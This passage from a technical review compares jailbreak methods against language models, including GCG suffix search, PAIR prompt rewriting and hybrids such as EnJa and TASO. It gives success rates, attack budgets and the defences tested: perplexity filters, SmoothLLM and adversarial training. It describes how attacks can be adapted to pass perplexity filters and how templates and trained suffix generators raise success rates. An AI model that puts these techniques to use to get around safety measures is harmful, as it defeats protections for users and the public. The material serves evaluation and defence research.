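On Zephyr, GCG would lead 53% to 48% if it were counted as one call and PAIR's penalty were left unchanged. If PAIR were also allowed to stop early, it would return to nearly 60%. With 100 requests and one run, the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

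### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, which suggests an obvious defence. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. If the tokens have probabilities p₁ to p_n, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_n)^(1/n)

A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold.

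Chao and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain JailbreakBench requests, so that none of them would exceed it. They also tested SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and follows the majority of the replies. These are the results on Vicuna.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 81% |
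| SmoothLLM | 5% | 39% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks but hardly affected PAIR. SmoothLLM also hurt GCG more, but it cut PAIR's success by more than half, so readable prompts can be fragile too. They don't always have low perplexity either, since the filter reduced PAIR's success against GPT-3.5 from 51% to 17%.

Both attacks prepared their prompts on an undefended model, without taking into account the filter that would check them. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that passes it. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) adapted several attacks to search for prompts that pass a filter.

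Their filter uses counts of adjacent token pairs instead of a neural network. The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The filter estimates each token's probability given the previous token by dividing the number of times the pair occurs by the number of times its first token occurs, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. It slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt, computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. At that threshold, 99.9% of windows of natural text pass.

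Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a bizarre one has a probability of one in a million. A window with four ordinary pairs and three bizarre ones has a perplexity of

(1,000⁴ × 1,000,000³)^(1/7) ≈ 19,300

and passes. With one more bizarre pair in place of an ordinary one, the perplexity is about 51,800, and the filter rejects the prompt. A suffix can therefore be quite strange, as long as it isn't strange everywhere. The window also prevents an attacker from diluting the suffix with readable text, as a hybrid attack might under a filter that averages over the whole prompt.

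Boreiko and colleagues changed GCG to draw only swaps that keep the prompt below the filter's threshold, and PAIR to discard prompts that exceed it. They tested ten open-weight models on 300 HarmBench requests and scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier. Without a filter, GCG succeeded 28% of the time on average and PAIR 13%. With the filter on, ordinary GCG fell to about zero, as in the PAIR paper, but adapted GCG still reached 24% and adapted PAIR stayed at 13%. GCG led on nine of the ten models both with and without the filter.

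GCG's success rate therefore fell almost to zero in the PAIR paper mostly because the attacker didn't know about the filter. On harder targets, the filter still lowers GCG's success rate when the attacker adapts to it. Against Llama 2 7B, the rate fell from 36% to 24%, though PAIR's was only 4% without the filter and 2% with it.

The strongest attack in the study uses a long handwritten prompt containing a suffix found by random changes. Its average success rate was 89% without the filter and 82% with it. Because the attack combines readable text with an optimised suffix, its success can't be credited to suffix search alone. Other methods are designed to produce fluent suffixes from the start, but the one included in this comparison averaged 10%.

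A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more ordinary prompts. When Boreiko and colleagues let only 95% of natural windows through, the random-search attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B fell to about 25% or less. But a long prompt contains many windows, so a filter that rejects one window in twenty would reject many normal prompts. Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 29% of the test requests when they were translated into German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

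They also tried filters that use the target model's own perplexity. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the adapted random-search attack succeeded 62% of the time against either type of filter. It needed about four and a half times as much computing against the model-based filter, because it had to run the model to check each candidate. Evaluators with a fixed computing budget could easily mistake this slowdown for robustness. Earlier attempts to adapt GCG to such filters had mostly failed, which made the filters look stronger than they were.

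All these attacks were tested under the same filter, but not with equal computing power. Each had its own stopping rule, and GCG's usual computing budget is far larger than PAIR's.

### Defences trained on one kind of attack

Developers can also train a model on the attacks. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B trained against GCG. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and, throughout training, updated some of them with a few more GCG steps against the current model. They then trained the model to make the target string less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it has the same base model and similar training but no such defence.

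| Target model | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| R2D2 | 5.5% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

GCG almost stopped working, while TAP's success rate fell by less than six percentage points. On the standard requests alone, GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. Some of the protection against GCG may be narrower than it looks, since the training directly opposed GCG's target string, and Geisler and colleagues later showed how much a different target can help the attack.

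Ehghaghi and colleagues found the reverse in SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to resist attack prompts in natural language. PAIR's success in ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench, where GCG's success rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the readable prompts used in training and the token sequences that GCG finds. That would explain why SafeRL gained no protection against GCG, but not why it became more vulnerable.

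A developer who trained and tested on the same type of attack would have judged either defence a success. Testing on both types measures a defence better, provided the attacks can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against gradient methods, automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, tailoring the attacks to each defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that these attacks got past 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks.

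The number is weak evidence about which kind of attack is best, because the headline result measures whether any method broke the defence, and an attacker needs only one that works. It does weaken the case for ranking GCG and PAIR by how well their standard versions do against defences. One small change to the code raised GCG's success rate under Boreiko and colleagues' filter from about zero to 24%.

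### One model, four results

Four of these comparisons include Vicuna. The first three used the 13-billion-parameter version and the last the 7-billion one.

| Comparison | Requests | Judge of the final replies | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 87% | 59% |
| Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 56% | 88% |
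| Boreiko and colleagues | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 70% | 19% |
| Menon and Cheng | 100 from JailbreakBench | Gemma 4 26B | 54% | 17% |

GCG's results range from 54% to 87% and PAIR's from 17% to 88%, so PAIR seems to be much more sensitive to the set-up.

The results from Mazeika and colleagues and from Boreiko and colleagues are the easiest to compare, because both used the HarmBench code and classifier, with Mixtral as the attacker model. On the same two types of request, Mazeika and colleagues measured success rates of 87% for GCG and 60% for PAIR. The rates from Boreiko and colleagues were lower, by a fifth for GCG and by two thirds for PAIR. The main difference between the studies is that Boreiko and colleagues gave every target model the safety instructions written for Llama 2, which probably explains most of the drop. Developers can easily add such instructions,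 so their effect may be more useful to know than which method ranks higher.

The attacker model is another setting that affects only PAIR. Menon and Cheng used Gemma 4 12B, which is much newer than Mixtral, and still got the lowest result. They note that its rewrites often stayed so close to the original request that the target refused them. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger attacker model raises success rates substantially, so each of these PAIR figures is specific to the attacker model used. GCG has no attacker model, but its results depend just as directly on the number of steps, which ranged from 10 to 500 in these studies.

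Most of the target models are old. Menon and Cheng published in October 2026, but their targets date from 2023 and 2024. In these comparisons, the newest model tested against both attacks is Qwen3 4B, from 2025, and the largest is Llama 2 70B. Current commercial models are far more capable, and many reason before they answer, which makes GCG's usual target string a poor fit.

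## Experiments that combine a rewritten prompt with an optimised suffix

If the two-factor argument is right, a prompt with both a new wording and an optimised suffix should succeed on requests where each method fails alone. Three research groups built such hybrids in 2024 and 2025, and each reported large gains on at least one model. In most of their comparisons, though, the hybrid also had more tries, a better suffix search or extra handwritten instructions, and any of these could explain the gain.

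### What a hybrid has to beat

Suppose a tester asks Alder 100 questions about conjuring. Suffix search gets an explanation for 60 of them and prompt rewriting for 50. A hybrid that succeeds on 75 has a higher success rate than either method, but an attacker could also run both methods separately and keep whatever works. If the two methods succeed independently of each other, the share of questions on which at least one succeeds is

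1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

Running both would therefore get 80 explanations, and the hybrid would be a step backwards.

Independence is only an assumption. Running both methods could get as few as 60 explanations, if rewriting works only on questions that suffix search can also handle, or all 100, if no question defeats both. A researcher who records which questions each attack succeeded on can count the actual number, but the hybrid papers mostly give only totals.

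The budgets must match as well. If the hybrid gets 1,000 tries per request, the separate methods should also get 1,000 in total, either split between them or all used on the better one. Both sides also need the same suffix search, attacker model and judge. Otherwise an improvement to one of these parts can look like a benefit of combining the methods.

### A handwritten template and a searched suffix

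The forerunner of these hybrids used a handwritten template instead of an attacker model. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a set of instructions into which any request can be inserted. They then added a suffix and used random search to raise the probability that the model's reply would begin with the desired word. For difficult requests, they started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. This attack later had the highest success rate under Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter.

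They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply the top score of 10.

| Target model | Template alone | Template and suffix | Template and suffix, starting from an earlier success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not given | 96% |

Without a suffix, the template never worked on the two Llama models but worked every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a suffix could not raise the success rate there.

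Sometimes the choice of template mattered more than the suffix search. Against GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely, and adding a suffix hardly helped. A template written for that model succeeded 72% of the time by itself and 100% with a suffix. The results were similar for R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. The standard template with a suffix succeeded 12% of the time, while a template with a different layout, unlike the attacks in R2D2's training, reached 90% without a suffix.

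The table shows the effect of adding the suffix to the template. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not run their suffix search without a template, so the table does not show how much the template contributed to the combined attack.

*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reran the attack on newer models. Its results confirm that the suffix often accounts for much of the attack's success. Before the suffix search, the attack succeeded 8% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and never against Llama 3.1 70B. After it, the success rate was 100% on both. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the rate rose from 28% to 56%, and a different search method, which doesn't need log probabilities, raised it to 98%. That method also raised the rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from zero to 40%.

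On Gemma 3 12B, the template seems to matter more than the suffix search. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) started from an ordinary suffix attack and changed one feature at a time. They optimised each suffix for one of 15 harmful requests and then scored it on 100 others. The handwritten template from 2024 gave the best results of the eight changes they tried, with an average score above 60% for every suffix. They attribute this mainly to the template, not the search. However, the test favours templates, because a template works the same way for every request, whereas the suffixes were scored on requests they had not been optimised for.

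Another of the eight changes kept the ordinary layout but started the search from handwritten jailbreak text instead of filler. This more than doubled the median score, but the results varied much more between runs. Readable text can therefore help a suffix search even as only a starting point.

### EnJa: a rewritten request, a connecting text and a suffix

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EnJa*, used an attacker model, Vicuna 13B, to write part of the prompt instead of writing it all by hand. The model rewrites the request to disguise its purpose, checks that the new version is still a request for the same thing, and drafts the beginning of an answer. A fixed passage, the connector, then adds instructions for how the target model should reply and includes the drafted beginning. Finally, a modified version of GCG optimises a suffix.

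Unlike ordinary GCG, the modified search penalises refusals that appear after a compliant opening, works on two suffixes at once, and starts from a suffix that did well on an earlier request. These are the success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | EnJa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64% | 27% | 94% |
| Llama 2 13B | 38% | 13% | 88% |

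On Llama 2, EnJa at first appears to easily outperform running GCG and PAIR separately. Even if GCG and PAIR had succeeded on entirely different requests, running both would have succeeded on only 91% of requests for the 7B model and 51% for the 13B model.

But the separate attacks differ from the components of EnJa. To save money, Zhang and colleagues took PAIR's figures from another group's benchmark, so a different group ran and scored those attacks. The GCG column is for ordinary GCG, without the three improvements used in EnJa, and removing any one of them from EnJa lowered its success rate. EnJa also has a connector, which neither GCG nor PAIR has.

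The connector mattered most. Without it, EnJa's success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 94% to 44%, below the 64% for ordinary GCG, even though the prompt still had a rewritten request and a suffix from a better search. With 50 requests, that 20-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, but a rewritten request followed by a suffix was clearly not enough to reach 94%.

Zhang and colleagues removed the connector, the drafted answer and each improvement to the search, one at a time, but they never removed the rewriting. A plain request with the connector and a suffix might therefore have worked just as well. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reached a 100% success rate on the same model and the same 50 requests with a handwritten template and a suffix, without rewriting, though they used a different judge.

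EnJa's judge may also have overcounted successes. It counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase and a classifier labels it harmful. Neither check compares the reply with the original request, so a harmful answer to a different question would count.

In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested closed models by combining several rewritten prompts with one or two suffixes that they had optimised on Llama 2. They counted a success if any combination worked.

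| Rewritten prompts | Suffixes | Queries per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 88% | 34% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 96% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 96% | 44% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 96% | 56% |

With ten queries to GPT-4, ten rewritten prompts and one suffix did better than five rewritten prompts and two suffixes. This suggests that another rewording helps more than another suffix, but the difference is only four requests out of 50.

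Extra queries alone could explain the whole increase on GPT-4. If every request had the same chance of success on each query, a rate of 34% after five queries would grow to 56% after ten and 81% after twenty. The measured rates grew more slowly, which would be expected if some requests were much harder than others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that suffixes can work on closed models if a rewritten prompt hides the intent. But they did not test the same rewritten prompts without a suffix, which they needed to do to show this. Persuasive prompts alone had already succeeded against GPT-4, so the suffix may have contributed little or nothing.

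### GCG inside the PAIR loop

EnJa rewrites the request before the suffix search begins. In *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025) instead added a suffix in every round of PAIR. They hoped GCG would keep the attack focused on the original request, since PAIR tends to drift from it.

They tested three open-weight models on requests from SORRY-Bench. They judged the replies with Llama Guard and with a model trained for SORRY-Bench, which they consider more rigorous because it caught harmful replies that Llama Guard missed. Each cell gives the success rate for PAIR, then for GCG with PAIR.

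| Target model | Llama Guard | SORRY-Bench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 44.0% → 78.0% | 75.8% → 87.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.4% → 24.0% | 31.4% → 24.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.0% → 79.0% | 58.4% → 91.6% |

On Llama 3, the gain is large with either judge. On Llama 2, the hybrid more than doubles PAIR's success rate when Llama Guard scores the results, but lowers it by seven percentage points when the SORRY-Bench judge does. The SORRY-Bench judge is more credible here because the hybrid used a version of Llama Guard to decide when to stop, which biases Llama Guard's scores in the hybrid's favour.

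The table has no row for GCG alone, so it can't show whether the hybrid beats running the two methods separately. If the two attacks succeed independently, GCG would have needed a success rate of about 80% on Llama 3 for the separate attacks to reach 91.6%, which would be unusually high for ordinary GCG on this model. On Vicuna, GCG would have needed only 48%, which is lower than any GCG rate for that model in the controlled comparisons.

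The larger problem is that Ahmed and colleagues used prompts another research group had generated in advance as their PAIR baseline, instead of running PAIR themselves. The hybrid wrote new prompts during the attack, using the target model's replies as feedback, and could try up to 50 times per request. On Llama 3, the extra tries and the feedback could account for the entire gain of 33 points.

The hybrid also used little of GCG. To save time, Ahmed and colleagues optimised a single token instead of a full suffix, and a complete attack took about 20 seconds. One token can make a difference, but using only one makes it even more likely that the gain came from the live PAIR loop. Running that loop with and without the token would show whether the token contributed.

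The same study has a cleaner experiment with WordGame, an attack that replaces the harmful words in a request with clues for the model to solve. Adding GCG barely changed the success rate, as measured by the SORRY-Bench judge. It went from 83.2% to 84.0% on Vicuna, from 56.6% to 56.8% on Llama 2 and from 82.0% to 80.4% on Llama 3.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the two attacks conflict because GCG is designed to make the model begin with the target string, whereas a model given a puzzle usually begins by solving it. A related explanation, based on the two-factor argument, is that WordGame already gets the model to start cooperating, so a suffix that makes a compliant opening more likely can add little.

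Two defences, JBShield and Gradient Cuff, blocked nearly all the PAIR and WordGame prompts. On Vicuna, GCG with PAIR still succeeded 37% of the time against JBShield and 58% against Gradient Cuff, but both defences stopped every attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3. However, in *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) defeated JBShield on Llama 3 8B with suffix search alone, after adapting the loss to the defence. Ahmed and colleagues did not test any closed models.

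### TASO: alternating between the template and the suffix

TASO, which Wang and colleagues developed from the two-factor argument, was tested with the best controls of the three hybrids. It starts with a short handwritten template and optimises a suffix for it. If the attack fails, the attacker model reads several failed replies and describes what went wrong. Each description becomes a new prohibition in the template, and the suffix search starts again. For example, if Alder agreed to explain the vanishing coin but then changed the subject, the next template would include an instruction not to change the subject.

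TASO keeps the request the same throughout, so it tests the effect of revising the instructions around the request, which is only one part of what PAIR does.

Wang and colleagues compared TASO with two reduced versions on 50 HarmBench requests. One revised the template without adding a suffix, and the other optimised a suffix for the original template. The fourth column below, calculated from their results, gives the success rate an attacker would get by running both reduced versions if the two succeeded independently.

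| Target model | Template only | Suffix only | Both run separately | TASO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 68% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 82% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88% | 78% | 97% | 90% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 86% | 96% | 92% |
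| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 86% | 78% | 97% | 90% |

TASO beats the suffix-only version on eight of the nine models. It beats the two versions run separately on only five, all Llama models on which revising the template alone never worked. On the last three models, where each version does well alone, an attacker might do better to run both separately. The figures in the fourth column are probably somewhat too high for these models, because some requests are hard for any attack. If the weaker version solved only requests that the stronger one also solved, the separate attacks would reach 88%, 86% and 86%, slightly less than TASO.

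This is roughly what the two-factor argument predicts, since a combination has little to add where one method already works well.

### How much 50 requests can show

The margin of error for a success rate p on n requests is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 88% of 50 requests, that is 9 percentage points. The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate. On Llama 2 7B, TASO's lead over the suffix-only version is 18 points, with a margin of

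1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 50) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points, so the true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 34 points. The calculation treats the two sets of requests as separate samples. Both versions attacked the same requests, so a comparison request by request would probably be more precise, but it would require the individual results.

By this standard, TASO's lead is clear on Llama 3 8B, barely clear on Llama 2 7B and borderline on Llama 2 70B. On the other models where it leads, the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues later tested TASO on 200 requests and got 88.5% on Llama 2 7B, which makes the 88% much more certain. They did not test the reduced versions on the larger set, so the 70% is still based on 50 requests.

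Llama 3.1 70B is the exception: the suffix alone succeeded on 100% of requests and TASO on 88%. The results differed on six requests, and TASO failed on all of them. If each of the six had been equally likely to favour either version, all six would favour the same one about 3% of the time. One such result among nine models wouldn't be very surprising, so this is weak evidence that revising the template does harm, but it does show that the revisions were unnecessary on that model.

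Averaged over all nine models, TASO leads the suffix-only version by 16 points, but the lead falls to 8 without Llama 3 8B. The suffix-only version's 10% on that model also seems to result from the particular template or search, because Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on it with a longer handwritten template, using AdvBench requests. TASO reached 88% on the same requests.

### Budgets and the two factors in TASO

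Wang and colleagues allowed the suffix-only version up to 50,000 queries per request and TASO up to 55,000, which is close enough for a fair comparison. They allowed the template-only version far fewer. On all six Llama models, it stopped without succeeding after an average of 45 queries, while the suffix-only version used between about 2,800 and 48,000.

Rewriting may still work on these models, even though its success rate was zero after 45 queries. Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts worked on most requests to Llama 2, but their method could try hundreds of prompts.

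The query counts also exaggerate the difference in computation. In a suffix search, each query is a quick check of the probability of the first word. When TASO revises a template, each query produces a full reply, which the attacker model then reads. On Llama 2 7B, the template-only version took 720 seconds per request, the suffix-only version 330 and TASO 561. The 720 seconds included waiting for GPT-4 Turbo, the attacker model, so they don't measure computation. A fair test would give the template-only version a similar amount of computation and check whether it still failed.

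The query counts also help explain why the suffix-only version failed. On Llama 2 7B, it used an average of about 3,000 queries out of a possible 50,000, so at most 6% of requests can have used the whole budget. Since 30% failed, most of the failed searches must have stopped early, either because they had already produced the desired first word or because the judge inside the attack accepted a reply that the final judge rejected. Getting a compliant opening was apparently not the main difficulty.

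This fits the rise in the second factor from 70% to 88%, because those figures are also the overall success rates of the suffix-only version and TASO. The simplest explanation is that nearly every reply opened compliantly with both methods, and revising the template helped by making the rest of the answer useful.

On Llama 3 8B, the suffix-only version averaged almost 48,000 queries, so nearly all the failed searches must have run to the end. The suffix alone apparently could not get a compliant opening from this model, and the revised template probably helped with that too. Wang and colleagues observed such an effect directly on Llama 2 70B, where the revised template raised the log probability of "Sure" from about −12 to −10 before any suffix search, making the word roughly seven times as likely. Rewriting can therefore improve both factors, and which matters more depends on the model.

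DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the only model in the table that reasons before it answers. TASO targeted "Okay" as the model's first word, because forcing "Sure" would have disrupted the reasoning. This avoids some of the difficulty that Kim and colleagues had with GCG's usual target. But revising the template alone succeeded 86% of the time, and adding a suffix produced only two more successes out of 50 requests. The suffix may have added so little because the model went through the template's prohibitions in its reasoning and followed them.

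The attacker model's ability seems to matter less in TASO than in PAIR, because summarising a failed reply is much easier than inventing a persuasive scenario. Against Llama 3 8B, TASO succeeded 88% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as the attacker model, 94% with Qwen 7B and 80% with Gemma 2 9B. The smaller models needed more queries, though, averaging about 12,500 and 25,300 compared with 5,400 for GPT-4 Turbo.

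### Adding a suffix to a finished rewrite

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler hybrid that comes closer to combining GCG and PAIR. They ran an existing rewriting attack to completion, then optimised a suffix for the resulting prompt. These are the results on Llama 2 7B, for the same number of requests.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAP, then a suffix | 26% |
| AutoDAN, then a suffix | 30% |
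| PAIR, then a suffix | 32% |
| TAP, then a suffix | 36% |
| Fixed template with a suffix | 70% |
| TASO | 88% |

All four did much worse than a suffix on the fixed template. PAIR followed by a suffix may even have done worse than its two parts. The HarmBench figures that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere are 44% for GCG and 10% for PAIR on this model. Running the two separately would then succeed about 49% of the time if they are independent, and at least 44% in any case. (Those figures come from different runs, so the comparison is rough.)

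Wang and colleagues blame the order of the steps, because the rewritten prompt can't change once the suffix search has begun. The order can't be the whole explanation, since the fixed template didn't change either and succeeded about twice as often.

A more likely reason is that the fixed template specifies how the model should begin its reply, which gives the suffix search a head start. PAIR's prompts may lack such an instruction, and some may have drifted from the original request, in which case even a successful suffix would produce an answer to the wrong question. The studies of attention suggest that the suffix may also weaken the effect of the rewritten text.

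In EnJa's ablation, a rewritten request combined with a suffix succeeded 44% of the time without the connector and 94% with it. In both studies, explicit instructions about how to answer seem to help a suffix much more than rewording the request does. Both results come from Llama 2 7B, which is unusually resistant to rewritten requests, so rewording may well help more on other models.

### Closed models and defences

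Against closed models, TASO uses random search and the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. It succeeded on 88% and 92% of requests to two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on only ten requests. TASO succeeded on eight (80%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. They did not run the reduced versions of TASO on these models, so it is unclear how much the suffix contributed.

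With a term added to the loss to fool Llama Guard, the attacks still succeeded 84% to 90% of the time when a version of Llama Guard checked the prompts. A filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B to zero but left TASO's at 88%, presumably because TASO's readable template lowers the average perplexity.

### Stronger suffixes in 2026

The hybrids' lead over suffix search depends on how good the suffix search is, and newer versions of the search have closed much of the gap. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 92% on Llama 2 7B under its stricter evaluation, without rewriting the prompt. The hybrids EnJa and TASO had reached 94% and 88% on that model. On Llama 3 8B, *TACS* (2026) reached 96% with a suffix search that selects its candidates more carefully, while ordinary GCG reached 20.5% in the same test. TASO's 88% on Llama 3 8B was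 far above the 10% for a suffix alone, but it is below TACS's result.

These studies use different requests and judges, so the differences between 88%, 92% and 96% mean little. The results do show that a high success rate on these two models no longer requires rewriting. A better suffix search could also improve the hybrids, since TASO and EnJa can use any search method. Testing whether rewriting still adds anything would require running the same improved search with and without it.

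The choice of search method can easily distort such a test. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four models, including Gemma 4 26B, with the same limit on computing power. The best method, PAL, had an average rank of about 3, compared with about 4.5 for GCG, although the two differ only in small details of how they draw candidates. A hybrid built on PAL could therefore beat plain GCG even if the rewriting contributed nothing.

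Their comparison also helps explain why random search works so well in the hybrids. A version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers had an average rank of about 5, nearly the same as GCG's. Most of GCG's strength may therefore come from testing many candidates and keeping the best, rather than from the gradient.

### When two rewriting methods are combined

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on whether two jailbreak methods usually work better together, though it does not cover optimised suffixes. The researchers used twelve simple ways of rewriting a request, such as translating it, scrambling its characters or setting it in a story. They applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 AdvBench requests and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

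A pair counted as a success if both changes were still visible in the final prompt and the pair had a higher success rate than either method alone. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the pairs met both conditions. No pair outperformed both of its methods on all three models.

A common problem was that the second step undid the first or couldn't work with its output. For instance, scrambling the characters first usually left text that the next method could not transform properly. Bugnot and colleagues set aside about half the pairs because too few of their prompts showed both changes. The share of prompts that showed both changes was therefore roughly twice as high among the remaining pairs as among all pairs, but still less than half.

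Their standard is easier to meet than the equal-budget one, because a pair had to beat only the better of its two parts, not both parts run separately. Even a tiny improvement counted, so some pairs may have succeeded by chance. On the other hand, the rewriting followed a fixed order and ignored the target model's replies. TASO optimises a new suffix after each change to the template, which should reduce this kind of interference.

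A fictional setting alone succeeded on 63% of requests to DeepSeek, 70% to GPT-3.5 and 47% to GPT-4, far more than any other method. Adding it to a weaker method usually improved greatly on that method, but the pair still did worse than the fictional setting alone. If the weaker method had been the only baseline, the combination would have appeared to work.

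## Language models that write suffixes, translate them or redesign the search

The hybrids in the previous section combine a suffix with a rewritten or handwritten prompt. A language model can also help search for the suffix by learning to write suffixes, turning an optimised signal into readable text, proposing candidates at each step, or writing the search program.

### Training a model to write suffixes

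GCG starts from filler on every request, although each finished run produces thousands of suffixes, many of which work. Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests, kept the successful suffixes, and used them to fine-tune Llama 2 7B to write a suffix for a given request. They tested the resulting model, AmpleGCG, against the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 requests that AmpleGCG had not been trained on.

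| Attack | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate | Time for all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, best universal suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, universal suffixes from the whole run | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

Most of AmpleGCG's lead over ordinary GCG comes from extra tries, since 257 GCG suffixes reach 94%. The trained model mainly adds speed, taking about four seconds per request. However, the times in the table leave out the time needed to produce the training data. Running GCG separately on the 100 test requests took 122 hours, so 445 requests would take about 540 hours. An attacker can also reuse the 257 universal suffixes on new requests without running GCG again.

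AmpleGCG's better claim is that it adapts the suffix to the request. For the test, Liao and Sun deliberately included 56 requests on which every candidate from single-request GCG had failed. AmpleGCG succeeded on 96% of these with 100 suffixes each, and the 257 universal suffixes on 80%. (The judging errors that Kumar and colleagues reported may have inflated both figures.)

AmpleGCG's suffixes are gibberish, like the ones it learned from. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a model to write readable suffixes instead. Their training alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker model builds a suffix one token at a time, proposing 48 possible next tokens for each partial suffix. The search favours those that give a low value of

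loss on the target string + λ × (−log p(suffix | request))

The first term is GCG's loss with extra weight on the early tokens. The second penalises text that is improbable under an ordinary language model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the second step, the attacker model trains on the best suffixes, which improves its next proposals. The method requires the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

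Training AdvPrompter against a 7-billion-parameter target took about 16 hours on two A100 processors. It could then write a new suffix in one or two seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for a GCG run on one request. AdvPrompter succeeded against Vicuna 7B on 88% of the test requests with ten tries and 33% with one, as measured by phrase matching. Universal GCG suffixes reached 83% and 37%, but their perplexity was about 91,000, compared with 12 for AdvPrompter's suffixes.

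With one try and the StrongREJECT judge, GCG scored 46% and AdvPrompter 23%. A single AdvPrompter suffix is therefore weaker, and the method relies on producing many with little compute. Some of the gain from extra tries doesn't require AdvPrompter's training, since Paulus and colleagues found that suffixes from a Llama 2 model without that training also succeeded more often with more tries.

Llama 2 7B was much harder to attack, and AdvPrompter succeeded on 8% of requests with ten tries at each. Starting its training from suffixes prepared against Vicuna 13B raised this to 46%, but nearly doubled the perplexity of the suffixes it wrote, from 87 to 159.

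Developers can also use a fast source of attack prompts to make models more resistant. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts and fine-tuned the target models to refuse them. With six tries per request, AdvPrompter's success rate fell from 82% to 4% on Vicuna 7B and from 93% to 2% on Mistral 7B. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. When AdvPrompter was trained again on the hardened models, its success rate recovered to roughly a third of its original level. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, and the results for R2D2 and SafeRL show that such protection may carry over poorly to other kinds.

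### Putting an optimised signal into words

GCG's suffixes sometimes contain meaningful fragments. Suppose a suffix gets Alder to explain the vanishing coin, and amid the noise are fragments that suggest a recipe and short sentences. A person could guess that the suffix works by asking for an answer in that form, and write an ordinary question that asks for the same thing.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) automated this guess in *Deciphering the Chaos*. They used an improved version of GCG to make a universal suffix on an open-weight model, then had the same model act as a translator. It described what the suffix seemed to mean and wrote ten readable prompts that combined this description with the request. Their perplexity averaged about 14, compared with about 2,000 for the original prompts.

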